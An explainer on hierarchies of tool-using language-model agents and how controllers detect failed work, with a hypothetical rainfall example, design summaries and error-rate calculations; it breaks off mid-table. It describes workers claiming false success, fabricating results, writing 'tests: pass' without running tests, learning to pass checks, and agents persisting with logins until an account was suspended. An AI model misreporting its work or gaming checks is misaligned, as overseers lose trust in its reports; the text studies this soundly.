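# Hierarchies of tool-using AI agents: can the controller tell when work below it has failed?

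## What a hierarchy of agents is and what it means to detect a failure

In a hierarchy of AI agents, one language model splits a task into parts, hands them to programs or other language models, and decides what to do with the results. Developers build these systems for jobs that are too long or too varied for one run of one model, such as a literature search, a software repair, or a customer file that needs six different lookups. The system only works if the model at the top can tell good work from bad, usually without having done the work itself. Testing whether it can is difficult because "noticing a failure" covers several different abilities.

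### Agents, tools, controllers and workers

An *agent* is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model chooses again. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader definition that includes chess programs and self-driving cars, but the agents in these hierarchies are all language models. The paper also distinguishes agents from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the order of the model calls in advance.

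A *tool* is a program that an agent can call, such as a search, a database query or a calculator. The smallest hierarchy is one agent above one tool. The agent sends the tool a request, receives its output, and uses or discards it. In the next larger hierarchy, a second agent replaces the tool. The upper agent is then the *controller* (also called an orchestrator, manager, supervisor or lead agent), and the lower one is a *worker* (also called a subagent or executor).

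OpenAI's developer documentation page *Orchestration and handoffs* describes a pattern called "agents as tools", in which the controller calls an agent just as it would call a calculator. More can go wrong with an agent because, unlike a calculator, it has discretion over what it returns. It picks its own steps, may skip some of them, and writes its own account of what it did. Hierarchies can also have more than two levels. *What are hierarchical AI agents?*, an IBM explainer by Belcic and Stryker, describes middle agents that consolidate the reports from below before passing them up, so the top controller reads a summary of summaries.

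A single agent with tools has every tool result in its input when it decides. A controller often has only what its workers wrote. In a group of equals, no member has the job of accepting or rejecting what another produces. *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (Moore, 2025) describes a spectrum from centralised to decentralised control, and some real products fall between the two. Anthropic's documentation for its coding product, *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, contrasts subagents, which return a result to the agent that called them, with teams, which have a lead but whose members message each other and claim jobs from a shared list.

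OpenAI's page also describes the "handoff", which transfers control of the conversation to a specialist agent, either permanently or for that branch of the work. Unlike in delegation, the first agent no longer supervises the second, so no controller is left to check the specialist's answer.

### A missing month of rain

Suppose a controller is writing a short description of a town's climate and needs last year's total rainfall. It tells a worker to read the twelve monthly files and return the sum. The worker reads all but October's, which records 65 mm, and reports 840 mm instead of the correct 905 mm.

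Nothing about 840 mm looks wrong, because the unit is right, the number is only 7% short, and a town that gets 905 mm in one year could easily get 840 in another. The controller divides by twelve, writes that an average month brings 70 mm of rain (it should be about 75), and moves on to temperature.

### What travels upward

A model can only act on what is in its input. The controller therefore can't respond to something that happened during the worker's run unless some trace of it reaches the controller.

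The controller usually learns what a worker did and found from a *report*, a message the worker sends back. In *Governance at the Boundary*, Li and Wang (2026) tested agents on simulated bank compliance cases and warned the controller that "you see only that report, not what it saw or did". In *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026), each subtask ends with a summary, a mark of "resolved" or "unresolved" and references to evidence. In *AOrchestra* (2026), a summariser reduces the worker's run to a few points on what is complete and what remains. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) criticises designs in which feedback arrives only after the worker has submitted its result or run out of time, when it is too late to steer the worker.

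The controller can also receive the product itself, such as a file, code or a table of figures. Or it can receive the *trace*, which is the full record of every action, tool result and message in the run.

*Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) formally models the controller's position. The manager in this model has full access to the task graph, information about the available workers and the message history, but it may not directly see the contents of the products or the workers' detailed logs. To see those for some task *T*, it has to take an action, Inspect(*T*). The controller must therefore decide where to look based mostly on the workers' reports, and a report that raises no suspicion gives it no reason to inspect. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about human supervisors of coding agents and extends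 it to language models that review the work.

A large part of the reason to delegate is to spare the controller from reading the whole trace, so sending it up every time would defeat much of the purpose. Anthropic's page lists summarised results as the reason subagents cost less than teams. Moore describes the trade-off in general terms: leaders who get no reports from below don't know the conditions on the ground, and leaders who get too many become a bottleneck.

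For the missing October, the options look like this.

| What the controller has | What it contains | What would expose the gap |
|---|---|---|
| A bare report | "840 mm" | Nothing in the text; only some other knowledge of that year's rainfall |
| A report with its coverage | "840 mm, from 11 files" | Comparing 11 with 12 |
| The product | A table with eleven monthly figures | Counting the rows |
| The trace | Eleven successful reads, and whatever happened with October | Finding the gap among the other steps and connecting it with the total |
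| An outside check | A fresh sum over all twelve files: 905 mm | Comparing 840 with 905 |

The second row requires only one extra number, which would be enough if whoever designed the report knew in advance to worry about coverage. If the worker had read all twelve files but misread one, the count would be correct and the total still wrong. The product can mislead too. If the worker had put a zero in the October row, the table would have twelve rows, and in a dry enough climate the zero would look plausible.

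Even a report that mentions the problem may not help. Xu and colleagues distinguish facts that a report leaves out from facts that it mentions without enough detail to answer a question about them. For example, "Read the monthly files; one had an access problem" mentions the problem, but the controller can't tell from it that the total is missing a month. Li and Wang use the term "fact attenuation" for cases where a worker finds a fact but it drops out of the text before reaching whoever has to act on it.

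An *outside check* tests the result against something other than the worker's account, such as a recomputation, a test or the state of the environment. It catches the rainfall error even if nobody guessed what kind of error to expect. But the check has to be fully independent of the worker's account. If the controller asks the worker to add up its eleven numbers again, it gets 840 again and has checked only the arithmetic. The controller also needs to be able to carry out the check. In *Agents that Matter* (2026), the lead agent reads everything its workers found but has no tools for acting on the environment, so a controller of that design could not open the October file itself.

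Giving the files to a second agent helps less when it runs on the same model as the worker. If the worker skipped October because the file had an odd layout, a controller running on the same model may well skip it for the same reason. A *shared blind spot* is the set of errors that the worker makes and the controller cannot see. Reid and colleagues call the general problem "monoculture collapse" and list it among the main ways multi-agent systems fail.

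### Loud and quiet failures

A *loud failure* produces a visible sign that something went wrong, such as an error message. A *quiet failure* returns a result that is well formed and plausible but wrong or incomplete. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) classifies failures by how visible they are, regardless of how much damage they do. Timeouts, missing tools and renamed parameters are all loud because the agent sees an error message, while a returned number that is 40% too high is quiet.

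A quiet failure can still be caught. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) gives the example of a negative price that arrives in the expected format. Any check of whether the value is a possible price will catch the error. But nothing outside the content signals the failure, so the agent has to examine the content itself.

The terms are not settled. *RITE* (2026) divides errors into "explicit" and "silent" in roughly the same way. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) instead uses "silent failure" to mean that an agent confidently states a result it never obtained. This second sense concerns what an agent reports to its reader rather than what a tool returns to the agent.

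A failure can also be loud at one level and quiet at the next. Suppose the October request timed out, and the worker got an error message, tried again, gave up, added the other eleven months and reported 840 mm. The failure was loud for the worker, but the controller received a total with no sign of the error. If the folder listing had left October out instead, the failure would have been quiet at every level, and a full trace would show eleven reads instead of twelve but no error. Better reporting fixes the timeout case but does little for the incomplete listing, because the worker had nothing to report.

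If the worker also says that it has finished the job and that the total includes all twelve months, this is a *false success*, a claim of completion that the state of the environment contradicts.

### Noticing, locating, responding, recovering

*Detection*, or noticing, is defined by behaviour. The controller detects a faulty result when it treats it as a problem by rejecting, questioning or flagging it. Kraishan codes detection from what the agent wrote, and accepts that an agent that registers an anomaly but writes nothing about it will count as having missed it.

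Locating a fault is a separate task from detecting a failure. *SemaClaw* (2026) lists three places where a failed task may have gone wrong: the controller's division of the work, the worker's execution, and the handoff between them. It notes that telling them apart requires reconstructing the full trace afterwards. October may be missing because the worker gave up on it, or because the controller pointed the worker at the wrong folder. In the second case, a better worker would not fix the problem.

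Responding is whatever the controller does next, such as repeating the job, giving it to another worker, opening the trace or warning the user. Recovering means that the task ends up right, including anything the error affected downstream. *RITE* cites earlier work that distinguishes recognising an error from correcting these effects. In the rainfall case, recovering also requires discarding the 70 mm average.

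A system can pass any of these steps and fail the next:

- The controller finds 840 suspiciously low and guesses at a mistake in the units. The worker confirms that the units are fine. The wrong total stands, and now it has a check behind it.
- The controller works out that October is missing, and sends the same request to the same broken tool. It gets eleven files again.
- The controller obtains the October figure and corrects the total to 905 mm, but the finished text still gives an average of 70 mm.

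A controller can also recover from a failure without detecting it. It might rerun the job for an unrelated reason, open the October file successfully this time, and finish with 905 mm.

A task-completion score is weak evidence about detection, because a wrong final answer can come from a controller that missed the failure or from one that detected it but could not work around it. Kraishan argues that these cases need different fixes, and so records separately whether the controller notices the failure, changes its plan, recovers, and repeats the same call.

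### How to measure detection

To count how many failures a controller catches, an experimenter has to know which results were faulty, and in ordinary runs the only way to find out is to redo the work. With *fault injection*, the experimenter knows where the fault is because they deliberately break one component at a chosen point, then watch how the system responds. Kraishan notes that engineers have long tested the dependability of conventional software this way. For the rainfall task, the experimenter would wrap the file-reading tool so that it returns an empty table for October, leave everything else alone, and run the task with and without the fault.

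Kraishan injects faults that fire once and do not leave the environment half-changed. Panthi and Abdelfattah alter only the text that the model receives, so they can score the agent's actions against the true state. Because the experimenter picks the faults, fault injection can show how a system handles an empty October file, but not how often that fault occurs in normal use.

When the faults are known, two rates describe a controller that accepts or rejects results. The *hit rate* is the share of faulty results that it treats as a problem, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound results that it treats as a problem. If 20 of 100 rainfall reports are missing a month and the controller rejects 15 of those 20, its hit rate is 75%. If it also rejects 8 of the 80 sound reports, its false-alarm rate is 10%. Neither rate means much alone. A controller that rejects everything has a hit rate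 of 100%, which is why a test also needs runs without a fault.

Some controllers score how suspicious a result is, and their hit and false-alarm rates then depend on the cut-off chosen. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots hit rate against false-alarm rate at every cut-off) doesn't depend on that choice. It equals the probability that a randomly picked faulty result gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly picked sound one, with ties counting half. Suppose two faulty reports score 0.9 and 0.4, and three sound ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The faulty report scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A high AUROC shows that the scores help separate faulty results from sound ones, but a controller with a badly placed cut-off can still miss faults or raise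 false alarms.

Finally, someone has to decide whether "the October data may need a second look" counts as noticing. This is a judgement about language, and two judges will sometimes differ. *Kappa* measures how far they agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people read 100 traces, each marks 10 as "noticed" and 90 as "missed", and they agree on 90 of them. Two people assigning labels at random in those proportions would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa divides the agreement above chance (0.90 − 0.82 = 0.08) by the maximum possible above chance (1 − 0.82 = 0.18), which gives about 0.44. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means full agreement. Both Kraishan and Xu et al. report kappa alongside the raw percentage, which is good practice because the raw percentage makes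 agreement look better than it is when one answer is much more common than the other.

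## How controllers assign work, check it and discard it

Whether a controller notices a bad result depends partly on the model and partly on the software around it. The software determines what the controller reads and which questions it must answer before the work moves on. Five published designs differ a lot in both respects, and the oldest is the easiest to follow step by step.

### Magentic-One: two loops and a stall counter

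Magentic-One is a Microsoft system for open-ended jobs on the web and in files. Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Magentic-One*, put a controller called the Orchestrator above four workers. WebSurfer operates a browser, FileSurfer reads documents, Coder writes programs and ComputerTerminal runs them. (ComputerTerminal contains no language model, so it is really a tool.)

The outer loop starts with the user's request. Before planning, the Orchestrator fills in a *task ledger*, a written memory with four kinds of entry: facts that are given or verified, facts to look up, facts to derive, and educated guesses. The guesses let the model record what it remembers from training while marking it as unconfirmed. The Orchestrator then writes a plan in ordinary language and assigns each step to a worker. The plan is a hint that the agents don't have to follow exactly.

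The inner loop hands out the work one instruction at a time. At each turn the Orchestrator looks at the task ledger and the conversation so far, and fills in a *progress ledger* by answering five questions:

1. Has the team fully satisfied the request?
2. Is the team going round in circles?
3. Is it getting anywhere?
4. Which agent should act next?
5. What should the Orchestrator tell or ask that agent?

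A yes to question 1 ends the loop. If the answers to questions 2 and 3 show a loop or a lack of progress, the Orchestrator adds one to a *stall counter*. While the counter is at two or below, the Orchestrator issues the next instruction as usual, so the team has a chance to recover from small errors. Once the counter passes two, the inner loop stops and the outer loop runs again. The Orchestrator works out what may have gone wrong, what it has learned and what to do differently, and revises the ledger and the plan. All the agents clear their contexts and start again. This continues until the Orchestrator judges the request satisfied or the run reaches a limit on attempts or time. The Orchestrator then reviews the full transcript and gives an answer, or its best guess.

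None of the five questions is about whether the last result is correct. The Orchestrator may consider that when it decides whether the team has satisfied the request, but the form explicitly requires it to check for stagnation, so a worker that quickly returns wrong answers appears to be making progress.

The Orchestrator sees more of the work than many controllers do. WebSurfer turns each instruction into a single browser action and sends back a screenshot and a written description. Fourney and colleagues compare this exchange to telephone technical support. The Orchestrator sees less when WebSurfer answers a question about a whole document by itself, which saves a lot of scrolling but gives the Orchestrator only the answer.

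### The missing October in Magentic-One

In a hypothetical run of the rainfall job, Magentic-One's task ledger lists the folder of monthly files as given, the monthly figures as facts to look up, the annual total as a fact to derive, and perhaps a guess from memory that the town gets "about 900 mm". Coder writes a short program that adds up the monthly figures and skips any file it can't parse. ComputerTerminal runs the program, which skips October's file because of its odd layout and prints 840.

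The Orchestrator now answers its questions. The request isn't satisfied yet, because the description still needs temperatures. The agents aren't looping, and they are making progress, since they now have a total. FileSurfer should go next and find the temperature files. The stall counter stays at zero, and the Orchestrator accepts the wrong total of 840. The guess of 900 doesn't expose the error, because 840 is close enough to it to seem right.

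Suppose instead that the program stops at October with an error message. The Orchestrator asks Coder to fix it, and the new version fails too. Each failed turn can add one to the counter, and the third pushes it past two. The Orchestrator then records that October is unreadable and plans another approach, such as looking up the figure on the weather service's website. This process handles the fault well when there is an error message, but nothing in it responds to the same fault when there is none.

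Clearing the contexts can make a silent failure harder to find. If trouble with the temperatures later triggers a new plan, the ledger remains and may by then list 840 mm as a verified fact. The agents no longer have the conversation where someone could have counted eleven files, though the Orchestrator goes back to the full transcript at the end.

A new plan also doesn't undo what the agents have already done. During development, a misconfiguration stopped the agents from logging in to a test website. They kept trying until the site suspended the account, and then they tried to reset the password. They detected that the login was failing but not why. Clearing their context would not have lifted the suspension.

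To measure what the ledgers contribute, Fourney and colleagues replaced the orchestrator with a simple one that only picks which agent acts next. Performance fell by 31% on the validation questions of GAIA, a benchmark whose tasks need web browsing, files and code. The swap removed the plan, the explicit instructions, both ledgers and the loop detection, so the drop can't all be attributed to the loss of error checking.

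In the paper's analysis of the logs, the most common problem was agents repeating actions that didn't work, followed by tasks marked complete without enough verification. Question 2 is meant to catch repetition, so in some runs the Orchestrator must have answered it wrongly or too late. GPT-4o labeled the problems and also powered most of the agents, so the analysis may miss some of the same errors the agents missed.

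### Magentic-UI puts the user in the team

The successor system, *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), treats the user as another agent the Orchestrator can delegate to, though the Orchestrator should try the other agents first. The plan becomes a fixed list of steps, which the user can edit and must accept before anything runs.

During execution, the Orchestrator tracks the current step and checks at each turn whether that step is complete and whether a new plan is needed. The published loop has no stall counter. If a single check finds that a new plan is needed, the system returns to planning, and the user has to approve the new plan.

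The workers also do more on their own. WebSurfer can take several actions per request, and returns a list of them with a screenshot of the final page. Coder runs its own programs and, if one ends in an error, rewrites it up to three times. These rewrites can hide a failure. If Coder's first program crashes on the October file and the second skips that file, Coder finishes with a program that ran without errors and a total of 840.

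Magentic-UI adds an *action guard* for steps that a user might regret. Developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs the user's approval and scrolling never does, while a separate model decides about the cases in between, such as clicking a button. Because the guard is meant to prevent damage, it isn't designed to stop a harmless action such as adding up eleven files.

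When all the steps are complete, the Orchestrator gives its answer, and the user can review the recorded actions or ask follow-up questions. A user who opens the list of file reads will find eleven entries.

### SearchSwarm: a brief goes down, a report comes up

Two designs from 2026 show the controller much less of the work below it. *SearchSwarm* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) handles research questions that take many web searches. A main agent sends written briefs to several subagents in parallel. Each subagent starts with only its brief in context and sends back a report. The main agent never sees the steps in between. All the agents run on the same model.

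The brief is the subagent's only source of background, so the main agent has to explain what to find, why it matters, what is already settled and which leads have failed. Subagents given a bare instruction tended to search aimlessly or re-investigate facts the main agent had already confirmed.

Because their steps are hidden from the main agent, subagents must attach a source to every important conclusion. The main agent can open those sources itself, and its instructions warn that subagents "may misread sources, draw stretched conclusions, or hedge over real gaps". It must verify anything that would change the direction of the research. For part of the training data, Lan and colleagues also paired a strong main agent with a weaker subagent, so that unreliable reports would force the main agent to check more rigorously.

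On GAIA, page visits made up 26.4% of the main agent's tool calls and new searches only 11.1%. Lan and colleagues take this as a sign that the main agent follows citations to check them. That's plausible, but the visit count doesn't show how often a check led the agent to discard a report.

In one published run, the main agent did doubt its subagents. The task was to identify an Australian motorway whose lead construction consortium had earlier built the first section of a national rail upgrade. Three subagents all named the Coomera Connector in Queensland. The main agent compared their reports with the question and noticed that the motorway and the railway had different consortia, with only one company, Fulton Hogan, in both. It sent out two more subagents. One reported that Fulton Hogan had led both projects, and the main agent kept its answer, which was correct.

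The same run also let an error through. The final explanation says that the name "Coomera Connector" became public in August 2025, but it also quotes a 2021 parliamentary answer that uses the name. The false claim cites a search snippet from a page the agent had not opened.

Citations help most with invented or misread facts. They help less with omissions, because a missing fact has no citation to check. If a subagent reported 840 mm and cited eleven files, a controller that counted them would find the gap, but it couldn't do this if the subagent cited only the folder.

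A subagent may also report before it has finished. When an agent fills its context, the software goes back one round and forces it to answer immediately. On BrowseComp, a set of hard search questions, many subagent runs ended at the limit of 50 turns. Subagents are told to state any remaining uncertainty, but their reports have no field for recording that they ran out of context.

### Recursive agents call copies of themselves

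In a recursive system, an agent can call a fresh copy of itself to do part of its task, and the copy can do the same. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, trained a single model to work at every level of the resulting tree, up to ten levels deep. The agents act by writing Python code and call a copy like any other function. The parent passes the child a goal and gets back whatever the child returns, which can be a message, a number or a list.

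The parent's code can therefore use a value before any model has read it. For the rainfall total, a parent might launch twelve children, one per file, and add up their results in one line. If the October child returns 0, the sum is 840, and the parent may never look at the twelve numbers. If the child crashes instead, the addition fails with a visible error, unless the parent's code skips crashed children.

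How much a parent can check depends on the task. In a crafting game that Gandhi and colleagues used for training, parents and children share an inventory, so when a child claims to have made four planks, the parent can easily check the inventory rather than rely on the child's report. On web research questions, the parent gets only the child's answer and would have to repeat the search to confirm it.

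In training, each agent earns a reward for its own success plus a bonus for its children's:

R = s + λ × (average s of its children)

Here s measures success at the agent's own task, from 0 to 1, and λ sets the size of the bonus. Software can compute s exactly in the crafting game. For subagents working on long documents and web research, Gandhi and colleagues used GPT-5-mini as a judge. They set λ to 0.4 for long documents and to 0 for the crafting game and web research.

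Suppose a parent has two children, one of which fails, and λ = 0.4. The parent's reward is 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.2 if it repairs the damage and succeeds, and 0.2 if it passes the fault on and fails. Catching an error therefore raises the parent's reward only by helping the parent itself succeed. The judge is used only during training, and after that only the parent assesses a child's work.

The recursive agents solved 88% of the hardest crafting tasks, compared with 20% for agents trained to work alone. But the 88% is a score for the whole tree, which could do well simply because the child agents rarely fail. Gandhi and colleagues suggest having stronger models verify the work of smaller ones as a next step.

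### A separate layer that detects and repairs

Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, separate checking from doing. Their system sits above tools rather than worker agents, so it belongs to the smallest kind of hierarchy. An execution layer calls the tools and drafts the answer, while a control layer watches it and works through a fixed sequence:

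- **Detect.** A monitor records every action, result, delay and error, and a detector looks for signs of failure such as a timeout, a missing field, conflicting sources or an endlessly repeated action.
- **Diagnose.** A classifier infers the likely cause.
- **Repair.** A policy picks a remedy from a table. A timeout calls for another try, a malformed request for new arguments, and stale documents for a fresh retrieval.
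- **Verify.** A verifier checks the repaired run or the final answer. If it rejects the result, the rejection counts as a new failure and goes through the same sequence.

Each repair, even a failed one, uses part of a budget with separate counters for retries, new plans, substitute tools, switches to another model, time and cost. When the budget runs out, the system gives a reduced answer, asks for help or stops. The policy first tries local repairs that use little of the budget, so it can keep the sound part of the work. In Magentic-One, by contrast, a new plan clears every agent's context.

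Babu and Agrawal tested this by injecting faults into 100 synthetic tasks with simulated tools. Their system completed 98.8% of tasks, compared with 94.5% for one that always retried and 93.8% for one that always made a new plan. With only one repair attempt allowed, the figures were 94.0%, 85.3% and 88.2%. Matching the remedy to the fault evidently makes a single attempt more likely to succeed. But they chose faults that the system could detect and used no live model, so the results mostly measure how well it responds to failures rather than how well it notices them.

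A separate test of quiet failures replaced correct tool outputs with plausible wrong ones. With the verifier on, the share of wrong answers that went undetected fell to 0.0%. I don't expect that result to hold in real use.

Babu and Agrawal define these faults as outputs that violate a task's success criterion, so a verifier that could test that criterion would, by definition, catch every one. But nobody supplies the criterion outside a benchmark. They also ran a small trial of 90 runs over 15 tasks, in which a live model chose the tools and wrote the answers.

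When the folder listing leaves out October, a verifier that compares the answer with the retrieved evidence finds eleven files and a total that matches them. To detect the omission, it would need the expected file count, which is twelve.

| Design | What the controller sees | What makes it reject work | What happens to rejected work | Who decides that the task is done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | The team's conversation, including screenshots | Loops or lack of progress, once the counter passes two | Agents clear their contexts; the revised ledger stays | The Orchestrator, or a limit on attempts or time |
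| Magentic-UI | Lists of actions and final screenshots | The Orchestrator wants a new plan, or the user steps in | The user approves a new plan | The Orchestrator, after the last step; the user can check |
| SearchSwarm | Reports with citations | A mismatch with the question, other reports or a cited page | The main agent sends out a new brief | The main agent, or a full context |
| Recursive agents | Returned values; in the crafting game, also the inventory | Whatever the parent's code or reasoning tests for | The parent ignores it, redoes it or delegates again | Each agent for its own task, the top agent for the whole |
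| Self-healing orchestrator | Every tool call, result and error | A failure signal or a rejection by the verifier | A targeted repair within the budget | The verifier, or an exhausted budget |

### What a short report saves and what it hides

A controller often cannot fit all of its subagents' work in its context. In SearchSwarm, the main agent's context holds 128,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read) and each subagent's holds 64,000. The main agent typically makes three to five subagent calls on the BrowseComp questions it gets right. Three full subagent contexts come to 192,000 tokens, 50% more than the main agent can hold.

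Gandhi and colleagues found that, partway through training on long documents, their top-level agent briefly started printing the entire text into its own context, which used up the space. It then went back to handing out chunks. Delegation with short replies works far better when context is limited. With contexts of only 8,000 tokens, recursive agents solved 95% of the crafting tasks, while single agents solved 24%.

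Delegation saves context, but it lets the worker decide what the controller learns. Citations are a compromise, because the controller carries only the pointers and opens the evidence it wants. But every page it opens uses some of the saved context, so it has to choose which pages to open, largely on the basis of the worker's report. Even then it may not get the original evidence, since SearchSwarm's page-reading tool returns a summary of the page. Small facts about the state of the environment, such as an inventory count or the number of files in a folder, look like a better use of context because they take only a few tokens and don't depend on the worker's account.

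### Following the procedure and getting it right

In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue that the orchestrators in software development don't verify output. They distinguish a *coordination contract*, which ensures that an agent followed the procedure and reached a declared end state, from a *verification contract*, which would establish that the output is correct. Their sample orchestrator accepts a job once the output contains "COMPLETE", no tasks remain open and there are at least two confirmations. A later component looks for the text "tests: pass". An agent can satisfy both checks by writing the right words, even if it ran no tests.

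The argument is conceptual, with no measurements to support it, and the sample code is schematic. The argument would be too strong as a description of the five designs above. Magentic-One's Orchestrator looks at screenshots and the output of executed programs. SearchSwarm's main agent can open a cited page, and a parent in the crafting game can look in the inventory. Babu and Agrawal make verification a fixed part of the process.

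The distinction is still useful for showing what must happen before a controller accepts a result. Magentic-One can accept the 840 mm without checking the files, because none of its five questions requires it to. A recursive parent can do the same. SearchSwarm's instructions require verification, but the main agent has to carry it out, and in the motorway run it missed a contradiction within its own explanation. The self-healing orchestrator comes closest to a verification contract, but it could still accept the 840 mm if its checks don't include the number of months. Romanchuk and Bondar make the same point about automated software tests, which show only that the code passed the checks somebody thought to specify.

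Magentic-UI leaves the final check to a person. Romanchuk and Bondar, whose main concern is human reviewers, argue that once results arrive faster than a reviewer can understand them, the reviewer keeps approving them but relies on proxies such as a green tick. Magentic-UI lets users run many tasks at once, but a user who needs fifteen minutes to check an answer properly can check only four an hour. Mozannar and colleagues, who built it, say the main limit is people's ability to oversee all these agents. Romanchuk and Bondar add that more automated checks make the problem worse, because reviewers look at the ticks instead of the work. They offer no data for this, and it presumably depends on whether the new checks catch more errors than reviewers miss by relying on the ticks.

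## Theory: what a controller's error rates imply for the whole system

A controller that checks its workers can accept bad work or reject good work. If we know the rates of both errors, we can use simple probability to calculate how often the finished job will be wrong, but some of the assumptions behind this calculation are doubtful for language models.

### Discard and try again

Suppose a worker gets a subtask wrong with probability p. The controller rejects bad work with probability d (its hit rate) and good work with probability f (its false-alarm rate). It discards rejected work and asks for fresh attempts until it accepts one.

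Take p = 0.1, d = 0.8 and f = 0.2, which are round numbers for illustration. Out of 1,000 attempts, 100 are bad and 900 are good. The controller rejects 80 of the bad ones and 180 of the good ones. That leaves 20 bad and 720 good attempts that it accepts, so 20 in 740, or 2.7%, of the accepted work is wrong. In general:

error rate of accepted work = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The denominator, here 0.74, is the chance that the controller accepts any one attempt, so the expected number of attempts is 1/0.74, or about 1.35. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) gives an equivalent formula for the share of accepted conclusions that are correct, under the heading "Acceptance is distinct from truth".

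So this controller cuts the error rate by almost three quarters but requires 35% more attempts. Only 80 of the 260 attempts it rejected, or 31%, were actually bad, because good work is so common that even a modest false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. Anyone who audited only the rejections would think the controller was doing a poor job.

False alarms have little effect on the quality of accepted work. They mostly cause extra attempts. Eliminating them would only lower the share of accepted work that is bad from 2.7% to 2.2%, while raising the hit rate from 80% to 90% would lower it to 1.4%. But a controller whose hit rate only equals its false-alarm rate achieves nothing, however high both are, because it rejects good and bad work in equal proportion.

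Suppose a job has five subtasks and all five must be right. The job fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, without the check and 1 − 0.973⁵, or about 13%, with it.

### A limit on attempts

Real controllers have budgets and cannot retry forever. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives an exact formula for this case. If A is the chance that the controller accepts an attempt, then the chance of ending up with a correct, accepted result within N attempts is

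[(1 − p)(1 − f) / A] × [1 − (1 − A)ᴺ]

The first factor is the share of accepted work that is correct, and the second is the chance that the controller accepts anything at all. (Iyengar's setting draws all N attempts and picks an accepted one at random, which gives the same probability as taking the first accepted one.)

With the numbers above, the system delivers a correct result for 72% of subtasks with one attempt, 91% with two and 96% with three, and the rate never exceeds 97.3%. The unchecked worker was right 90% of the time, so a controller that can reject work but can't ask for another attempt delivers fewer correct results than no controller at all. Its one advantage is that 26% of its subtasks end with an explicit rejection and only 2% with an accepted wrong answer.

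### Retries that repeat the mistake

The model's most doubtful assumption is that every attempt is independent and has the same error rate. For example, a worker that skipped October's rainfall file because of its odd layout will probably skip it again on a retry.

Iyengar shows how wrong the assumption can be. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them at least once in ten tries. Its actual solve rates on individual problems imply only 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Asking a different model may not help much, since the per-problem solve rates of this model and Gemma-7B have a correlation of 0.80. Current models solve far more of these problems, but there is no obvious reason their remaining failures would be spread evenly.

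When errors cluster this way, discarding and retrying works much less well than the model predicts. Suppose the worker always fails on one subtask in twenty and errs on about 5% of attempts at the others. The average error rate on a first attempt is still 10%. On the hard subtasks, the controller catches the error 80% of the time, asks again, and gets another wrong answer. If it never gives up, it eventually accepts a wrong answer to every one of them, after five attempts on average. Overall, 6.3% of accepted results are wrong, rather than the predicted 2.7%.

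The problem here is that the controller keeps retrying until it accepts an answer. With a limit of three attempts, it would accept a wrong answer on about half of the hard subtasks (1 − 0.8³ = 49%) and have no accepted answer for the rest. Those remaining failures would be visible, which is usually better than accepting a wrong answer unnoticed.

A worker that reads the controller's objections and rewrites its report may also become better at passing the check without becoming better at the work. To add up the risk of false acceptance over many decisions, *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* requires a bound on the risk at each decision, given everything that happened before it. A low average false-acceptance rate on a fixed test set does not provide that bound.

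The assumption that subtasks are independent matters much less. If each of five subtasks has a 2.7% chance of being wrong, independence gives a 12.8% chance that at least one is wrong. That chance cannot exceed 13.5%, five times 2.7%, however the errors are related. If errors tend to cluster in the same jobs, fewer jobs fail than under independence. The bound does not cover a subtask that uses the result of an earlier one. A wrong rainfall total makes the monthly average wrong too, so the second subtask's error rate is no longer 2.7%.

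### Errors that the controller cannot see

So far the controller has had the same chance of catching every error. Suppose 30% of the worker's errors fall in a blind spot that the controller shares, so they always get through, while the controller still catches 80% of the rest. Out of 1,000 attempts, it now accepts 30 errors from the blind spot, 14 of the other 70, and the same 720 good attempts. The error rate of accepted work is 44 in 764, or 5.8%, and a five-part job fails about 26% of the time, twice as often as without the blind spot.

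This calculation assumes that the controller accepts every blind-spot error. A controller that raises false alarms at random would also reject some of these errors by chance. If it rejects 20% of them, the same share as for good work, the error rate is 5.0%.

Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, describes the same effect with a correlation. If a generator errs with probability p, a verifier misses errors with probability q, and ρ is the correlation between the two events, then a wrong result gets through with probability

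pq + ρ√[p(1 − p)q(1 − q)]

With p = 0.1 and q = 0.2, 2% of all attempts end as undetected errors if the two error rates are independent. A correlation of just 0.2 raises this to 4.4%, the same as the blind spot above (44 in 1,000). At the highest possible correlation for these rates, about 0.67, the verifier catches no errors. Banu cites an older software engineering study by Knight and Leveson, which found that independently written versions of a program failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict. Two copies of one language model have far more in common than those programs did.

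For a single checker, a blind spot amounts to a lower hit rate, in this case 56% instead of 80%. Measuring the hit rate on the worker's own errors accounts for the blind spot, but an experimenter who injects other faults may measure 80% and miss it.

### A second opinion

One response is to add a second checker and accept only work that both approve. This cuts the error rate from 2.7% to 0.7% if the checkers make their mistakes independently, but only from 5.8% to 5.4% if they have the same blind spot.

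| Checkers that must all approve | Accepted work that is wrong | Five-part jobs that fail | Accepted work that is wrong, with the blind spot | Five-part jobs that fail, with the blind spot |
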